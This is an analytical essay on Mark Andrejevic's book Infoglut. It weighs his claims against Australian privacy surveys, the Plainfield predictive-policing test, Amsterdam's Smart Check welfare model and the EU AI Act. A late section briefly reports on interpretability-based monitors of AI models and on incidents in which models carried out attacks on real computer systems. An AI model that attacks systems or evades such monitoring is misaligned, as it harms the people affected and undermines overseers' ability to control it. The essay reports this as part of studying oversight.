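Ford wrote that the book "does not exactly point readers in concrete directions", although he thought this left them free to work out their own. The book recommends criticism that examines its own assumptions, along with public control over the knowledge drawn from databases.

The last chapter, *Cutting Through the Glut*, opens with a pollster for Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign, who said that fact-checkers would not dictate how it was run. Commentators then argued over whether fact-checks were themselves accurate. People who dismiss fact-checkers as biased usually trust something else instead, such as their gut, a betting market or an algorithm. Andrejevic wants critics to be equally suspicious of these. Someone who stops believing climate scientists because they depend on grants should also ask who pays the television host they trust instead. He calls this "reflexivization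 of reflexivization", and hopes it will lead to a "rehabilitation of symbolic efficiency", in which good accounts regain some power to settle arguments. Ford compares him to the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who studied the social position of sociologists to make their findings more secure.

This remedy relies on persuasion, which Andrejevic thinks has lost much of its force. An audience that ignores a good argument about the climate may also ignore one about why it trusts Glenn Beck. The later chatbot experiments are more encouraging, but the chatbots worked by answering people's evidence rather than by making them reflect on their habits of doubt.

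On databases, McVey quotes the book's call to "gain control over the forms of post-comprehension knowledge" and to stop them from displacing explanations. When Sylvia asked what this would look like in practice, Andrejevic called this "the key question". He began with Hegel, whose philosophy repeatedly examines its own conditions, and conceded that this was "very abstract". More practically, he said, it meant refusing to rank correlations above causes and continuing to take narratives and human subjects seriously.

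Andrejevic made his most concrete proposal when asked about Ello, a new social network that promised to respect its users' privacy. He said public money could pay for communication platforms, as it does for the BBC. Such a platform would not have to make money from its users' data. He called Facebook "breathtakingly inefficient" because it gathers and stores far more data than people need in order to share things with each other. He also wanted universities to support a public system of academic publishing, so that companies could no longer charge $45 for an article.

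Public funding would remove the commercial motive for collecting so much data. Public broadcasting is a fairly hopeful precedent, since its American audience was much better informed about Iraq than Fox's. But a government could still mine the records of a public network, and several of the book's examples involve police and intelligence agencies. A public alternative to Facebook would also not affect an insurer or employer that collects data through its own business. Those cases need rules about what the owners of data may do with it, and Andrejevic does not propose any in the interview.

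Andrejevic preferred to talk about power rather than privacy because the law tends to treat privacy as personal property, so it has difficulty recognizing harms that do not reduce the value of someone's property or reputation. The law also deals with people one at a time, whereas thinking about power lets groups "recognize their shared interest" in resisting a disadvantage. For example, if an employer screens applicants by which browser they use, a privacy complaint would probably fail because the browser is hardly a secret, but the rejected applicants could together demand that the employer justify the test or drop it.

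But they would first have to know that they were a group. People whom an employer has rejected for using the wrong browser don't know what they have in common, so they can't recognize each other and organize as women or tenants can. The harder the pattern is to foresee, the harder it is to organize against. Somebody with access to the system, such as a regulator, would have to find the pattern and tell them.

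Andrejevic also told Sylvia that he did not believe in a "singularity", usually understood as a point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. He thought data could never become independent of the people who collect it and design the algorithms, even if those people build machines that redesign themselves. This matters for his remedy because other people can contest human decisions about a system. He admitted that the view was speculative and "maybe too categorical". It is also less reassuring than he seems to want, because people can influence a system without being able to foresee what it will do, as he argues about data mining.

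### The "powerless" Australians

Ford's other reservation was that the book contains no fieldwork, which he called an invitation to anthropologists. But Andrejevic was collecting evidence at the time. In the book's acknowledgments, he credits the Australian Research Council grant that also paid for the survey in *The Big Data Divide*. The survey team telephoned randomly generated numbers between November 17 and December 14, 2011, and interviewed 1,106 adults across Australia, 642 on landlines and 464 on mobile phones.

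Of these, 59 percent said that websites collected too much information about people, 56 percent opposed advertising based on tracking, and 73 percent said they needed to know more about what companies did with their data. Almost all supported new laws, with 96 percent wanting companies to have to delete personal data on request and 95 percent wanting them to have to notify people at the moment of collection. The article puts support for a "do not track" option at 95 percent in one place and 92 percent in another. Andrejevic probably copied the 95 percent from the notification result by mistake, and the difference hardly matters. Respondents only had to say whether there should be a law, and they gave up nothing by saying yes. In an American study that he cites, 60 percent said they would opt out of tracking if they could.

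Andrejevic followed the survey with 27 interviews and three focus groups in Melbourne, Sydney and Brisbane. The interviewees were 19 women and 8 men aged 19 to 37, and the focus groups had 16 women and 6 men aged 20 to 31. The researchers recruited participants in public places and accepted only experienced internet users for the interviews. They also tested the focus group format on undergraduates in a seminar and included some of the students' comments. Andrejevic acknowledges that the sample was disproportionately young and female, and he planned to correct this later. The sample can show how some people thought about the issue, but not how common those thoughts were among Australians.

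One participant summed up their feelings about data collection as "powerless", and several others in the group of seven had written the same word in their notes. A 29-year-old woman explained why she never read privacy policies: "I just click agree, because what else can I do?" She said Facebook had become important for her career and for keeping in touch with people. Others were annoyed at being "forced or bribed" to share information, even when they considered it too mundane to hide.

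These answers are decent evidence against a common explanation of the "privacy paradox", in which people say they worry about privacy but go on using services that track them. Companies like to infer that their customers don't really mind. Andrejevic argues that they do mind but see no acceptable alternative, and the woman who clicks "agree" fits this well. "Powerless" still needs some qualification, because 69 percent of the survey's respondents had refused to use a site or application because it requested too much information, and 79 percent had refused to provide information, according to the University of Queensland (2012), which announced the results. People can evidently refuse some services, but they have much less choice about the ones their friends and employers use, and no chance to bargain over the terms.

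Later surveys found similar attitudes. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) reported that a majority of Americans were "resigned" to giving up their data. The Consumer Policy Research Centre's *Australians in the dark on how companies track and target them* (2024) found that more than 70 percent of 1,000 people felt they had little or no control over what online businesses shared with each other.

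Andrejevic also wants the interviews to support a bolder claim, that his participants were vague about the harms of data mining because it really is unpredictable. They were upset, but when he asked what harm they feared, they mentioned identity theft and targeted advertising without much conviction. He calls this an "interpretive, speculative claim", and the evidence for it is thin. People are often vague about things they haven't studied. The woman's complaint about Facebook would make equal sense if the company only stored her messages and never searched them for patterns. And in 2016 Andrejevic said that the people he talked to very rarely thought that data mining might affect employment, which suggests that they had little idea of the sorting he was worried about.

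Cyber Daily's *Most Australians have ‘fractured awareness’ of digital privacy* (2026) describes a Monash University survey of 239 Australians that has the same ambiguity. Most respondents felt that companies were misusing their data but could not say how. Omar Haggag, who wrote the study, blamed systems that are "too complex or opaque", much as Andrejevic had. But fewer than one in five respondents understood how online tracking works, which is something people can learn. A better test would be to ask data-mining specialists what they fear. If they were as vague as the public, unpredictability would be a good explanation, but if they could list specific harms, the public's vagueness would look more like a lack of information.

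Ford wanted anthropologists to study the companies that mine data and find out whether their everyday practice contradicts what they say about big data. Andrejevic instead surveyed the people whose data these companies mine, who cannot know whether a manager acts on a correlation without asking for a reason.

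## Automated decisions by governments since 2017

The Australians Andrejevic interviewed could not say what harm data mining might do to them. His next major example was the police, who can do more obvious harm with data mining than a website can. In *To Preempt a Thief*, Andrejevic (2017) argued that predictive policing replaces prevention with preemption. Prevention means changing the conditions that lead people to steal, while preemption means having an officer on the spot just before they do it. In the standard success story, from Santa Cruz, California, an officer ate lunch in a parking lot because it was on that shift's list of predicted locations, and arrested two women who were trying to break into cars. The list was useful even though nobody had asked why people broke into cars.

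Andrejevic worried that officials would stop asking about causes. He quotes Barbara Boxer, then a US senator. When an interviewer pressed her in 2015 about what caused the rise of the Islamic State, she replied, "I'll leave that to you," and added that her people were threatened and she was going to act.

The article also argues that preemption needs a new kind of surveillance. A shop camera deters people who know about it, so even a fake one helps. Preemption targets people the authorities believe no camera can deter, so the surveillance can be secret but has to cover everyone. No staff could process that much information, which pushes the police to automate the analysis and eventually the response. Andrejevic's book *Automated Media* (2020) applied the same reasoning beyond policing.

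Many people in 2013 worried about privacy and discrimination, as Gandy and Lyon had for decades, so later scandals about either do little to confirm *Infoglut* in particular. Its more distinctive forecasts were that institutions would act on patterns nobody could explain, that they would lose interest in causes, and that the public would never catch up with the owners of the data.

### How the police forecast crime

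Place-based forecasting grew out of maps of crime "hot spots". PredPol, a company that later renamed itself Geolitica, used a model first developed for earthquake aftershocks. The idea is that a burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while. In a simple version, the expected rate of crime in one small area at time t is

rate(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the area's usual rate and the sum runs over past crimes there, at times tᵢ. Each crime adds a boost that fades at a speed set by ω, and θ is the number of further crimes that one crime sets off on average. The software estimates these numbers from police records, calculates the rate for every square on a map, and lists the highest-scoring squares for the next shift.

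Predictive policing does not really fit Andrejevic's idea of knowledge without comprehension, because its developers had ideas about how offenders behave. Marciniak's *Infrastructure shortcuts*, which draws on interviews with police staff and software companies, reports that PredPol's co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham compared offenders to foragers who prefer familiar ground. One developer told Marciniak that the company could publish its algorithm without losing its market position, because the hard part was the "plumbing" that connects it to police databases. The companies also expected patrols to deter offenders, which requires offenders to notice a police car and respond sensibly, whereas Andrejevic had described preemption as a strategy for people who do not respond this way.

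HunchLab, a rival program, is closer to what the book describes. It added the locations of bars and schools, the dates of home games and the phases of the moon. Its data showed fewer aggravated assaults in Chicago on windy days and more car thefts near schools in Philadelphia. Andrejevic pointed out that the police could adjust their patrols accordingly without asking how wind was related to assaults.

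### The test in Plainfield

Andrejevic treated these programs as apparently successful. He cited research by PredPol's own developers in Los Angeles, who estimated that patrols prevented 4.3 crimes a week when the model chose the locations, compared with two when human analysts did. A year earlier he had said that the usefulness of such knowledge was more assumed than demonstrated, and he should have been as skeptical here.

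Journalists independently tested Geolitica's crime predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) explains that they found the predictions on an unprotected server. The software produced 80 predictions a day, each naming a type of crime, a square about 500 feet across and a police shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. Between February 25 and December 18, 2018, officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 predicted locations at the right time, and the department said even those visits were coincidences. This made the test unusually reliable, because patrols were unlikely to have deterred the predicted crimes. The journalists excluded the visited locations, compared the other 23,631 predictions with crime reports, and found that fewer than 100 were correct.

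The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that 32 of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault came true, or 0.6 percent. The rate for burglary was 0.1 percent. The journalists concluded that the software was slightly better than choosing locations at random.

That seems too harsh for robberies and assaults. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or roughly 465 squares of the size the journalists used (they generously allowed 600 feet a side). There were 139 reported robberies and assaults in 297 days, or 7,128 hours, so a square and shift picked at random would have matched one with a probability of about

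139 × (1/465) × (11.25/7,128) ≈ 0.0005,

or once in about 2,100 tries. The software managed once in about 180. It was therefore roughly ten times better than chance and still wrong more than 99 percent of the time, for the same reason that a good test for rare targets produces mostly false alarms. Unreported crimes would improve its record somewhat, but even doubling 0.6 percent would not make much difference.

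It is fairer to compare predictive policing software with an experienced officer, who also knows where robberies happen, than with random guessing. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in 2019 that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves. Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year, and Captain David Guarino doubted that the department had used the software "that often, if at all." When The Markup asked the 37 other departments in its earlier investigation, none could name an arrest that came directly from a prediction. Andrejevic had feared automated decisions about armed response, but these police forces seem to have mostly ignored the software.

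The same journalists had found in 2021 that the software disproportionately sent police to low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods, which supports McVey's objection about unequal targeting. Inaccurate forecasts can also harm these neighborhoods if officers follow them.

Geolitica arranged to shut down at the end of 2023. Its customers moved to SoundThinking, which had bought HunchLab in 2018. SoundThinking said it was not buying Geolitica's prediction code. Marciniak thought predictive policing might already have passed its peak, because some British and American police forces had dropped it. But in August 2025 the British government announced plans for a real-time map, to be ready by 2030, that would predict where crime was likely.

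Newark, a larger city in New Jersey, used crime data differently. Its analysts compared the locations of aggravated assaults with land use and found that many happened in vacant lots. A housing organization then gave priority to building on those lots, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. This is good evidence for Andrejevic's distinction between prevention and preemption, because a likely cause suggested remedies that a list of patrol locations could not. But the analysts found that cause by searching a database, so data mining doesn't have to replace explanation.

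### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful with welfare algorithms, because the national government had used one to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials who reviewed the flagged families received no information about why a family had scored highly. *Infoglut* had warned about something very similar.

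Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to send to investigators, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. They found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, catch more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

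The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which in its basic form adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅).

Here p is the estimated probability that an application deserves investigation, b is a constant, each x is a characteristic and each f is a curve learned from the data. Anyone with the curves can see how much an extra address raises or lowers a score.

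Fairness was harder. The city wanted applicants from different groups to face the same chance of a mistaken investigation, which is the product of two other numbers:

wrongly flagged / all applicants = (flagged / all applicants) × (wrongly flagged / flagged).

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model flagged 53.04 percent of non-Dutch applicants, and 33.33 percent of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants. It flagged 34.58 percent of Dutch applicants, and 39.60 percent of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of all Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged, although a flag was more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch. As long as the model wrongly flags some people, both error rates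 can be equal across groups only if it flags the groups at the same rate.

The city tried to fix the first disparity by changing how much weight each past case had in training. Among applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse among applicants whose cases had not deserved investigation. In tests, the reweighting removed most of the disparity, and the model also seemed 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

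A council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates had opposed the project before any of these tests. It persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables. In March 2022, two months before the city ran its first model, the council asked officials to stop the project altogether, arguing that the system was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

The city went ahead with a pilot in the summer of 2023, running nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the cases that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, ended the pilot that November. He later said he would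 have found such a biased algorithm very difficult to justify. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, whose own mistakes had affected women and Dutch nationals more.

### Explanation, accuracy or biased data?

Plainfield's model had a fairly simple theory behind it, and its main problem was that its predictions were almost always wrong. It therefore supports *Infoglut* less than a case that failed for lack of an explanation would.

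Smart Check failed even though the city could see how the model worked. Some of the trouble came from the training data. Over half of the past cases were labeled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of applicants, so the model probably overestimated how many applicants needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports thought the city could easily have fixed this by requiring a higher score before flagging anyone. The city also admitted that deciding which past cases had deserved investigation was partly subjective.

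The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and may have been partly due to chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women, which is 22 percent more. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in 12. A longer pilot could have shown whether the reversal was due to chance, but only by exposing more people to mistaken investigations.

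Andrejevic could reply that a readable formula isn't an explanation. One of the curves might show that a fifth address raises an applicant's score, but not why people with five addresses make mistakes on their forms. Perhaps they are sleeping on friends' sofas and losing their mail, and need help with the form more than they need an investigator. The city should have wanted to know such causes, but the objection doesn't show that knowing them would have fixed the model. Inaccurate predictions and poor training data are enough to explain most of what went wrong.

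The childcare scandal supports the book better, because an official who doesn't know why a computer flagged a family can't easily tell whether the suspicion is reasonable. Andrejevic's point about who chooses the question is also well supported. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The same sort of software could do that, but the city had chosen to look for errors.

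### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, restricts several of the practices in the book. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned systems that estimate a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already relies on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban covers predictions about people, so it doesn't stop the police from using software like Geolitica's, which forecast burglaries on particular streets.

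A second ban, in force since the same date, prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. One reason given in the Act's preamble is the weak scientific basis for such systems. Andrejevic similarly said that neuromarketers had to demonstrate their claims. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't apply to most of the sentiment analysis described in the book, which relies on written posts. It also doesn't apply to advertisers who study shoppers' faces.

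The Act's provision most relevant to the book is the right to an explanation. It applies to decisions that involve AI systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and eligibility for welfare. People significantly affected by such a decision can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right and most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as these.

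An employer could probably comply by telling a rejected applicant that the software had marked her down for her web browser, even if the employer did not know why browser choice predicted anything. The explanation would still be valuable, because applicants who learned the reason could discover that they had something in common and challenge it together. Andrejevic wanted this but had not explained how to achieve it.

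### Can anyone explain the newest models?

Andrejevic's claim about incomprehensible machines was weak for the examples of Mercury owners and browsers, but it fits large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude much better. These are neural networks whose behavior comes from billions of numbers that software adjusts during training, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do.

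Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a change of plan at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its interpretability team had mainly aimed to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and showing how the parts interact. That proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support the monitors that Anthropic runs on its products, although the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

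Companies have released extremely capable systems before anyone could fully explain them, which matches Andrejevic's 2013 forecast. He was less accurate about motives. He expected people who had working predictions to stop caring about why they worked, but these companies pay researchers to look for explanations, because a model that acts on its own can do something harmful that nobody predicted. Lindsey lists recent incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, in which investigators needed to know what a model had been "thinking".

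Reading what a model writes about its own reasoning is easier, but it may be getting less useful. Lindsey notes that a recent Claude model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps.

### The divide in 2026

In 2016 Andrejevic predicted that cheaper computing would not close the big data divide, because the owners of the infrastructure would always stay ahead. Language models seem at first to contradict him. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and anyone can download an "open-weight" model, whose trained numbers are public.

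Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the remaining gap between open-weight and closed models by finding how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier major releases had mostly arrived two to six months late. The gap has therefore moved and persisted, as Andrejevic said it would, and it may be larger than measured because companies can keep stronger models private. For most purposes, though, a three-month delay is hardly a serious disadvantage.

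Running these models is still expensive. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers set in training. At half a byte each, they would take up 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data.

The more important objection is that Andrejevic's divide was about access to data on people, which a downloaded model does not provide. A job applicant who runs Kimi on a rented server learns nothing new about an employer's records, while the employer can use the same model to search them. People who chat with a company's AI also give it more data. Even the police can be on the disadvantaged side of the divide. Marciniak warns that forces which pay private companies for analysis may lose the ability to understand and revise it.

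Outsiders have sometimes managed to test these systems by other means. When journalists requested Smart Check's code and documents, Amsterdam provided them. Privacy law kept individual records secret, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals, which showed that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a disparity the city had not checked for. The Plainfield test depended much more on luck. Journalists came across the predictions on an unsecured server, and of the 38 police departments they asked for patrol records, only Plainfield supplied enough to test the predictions.
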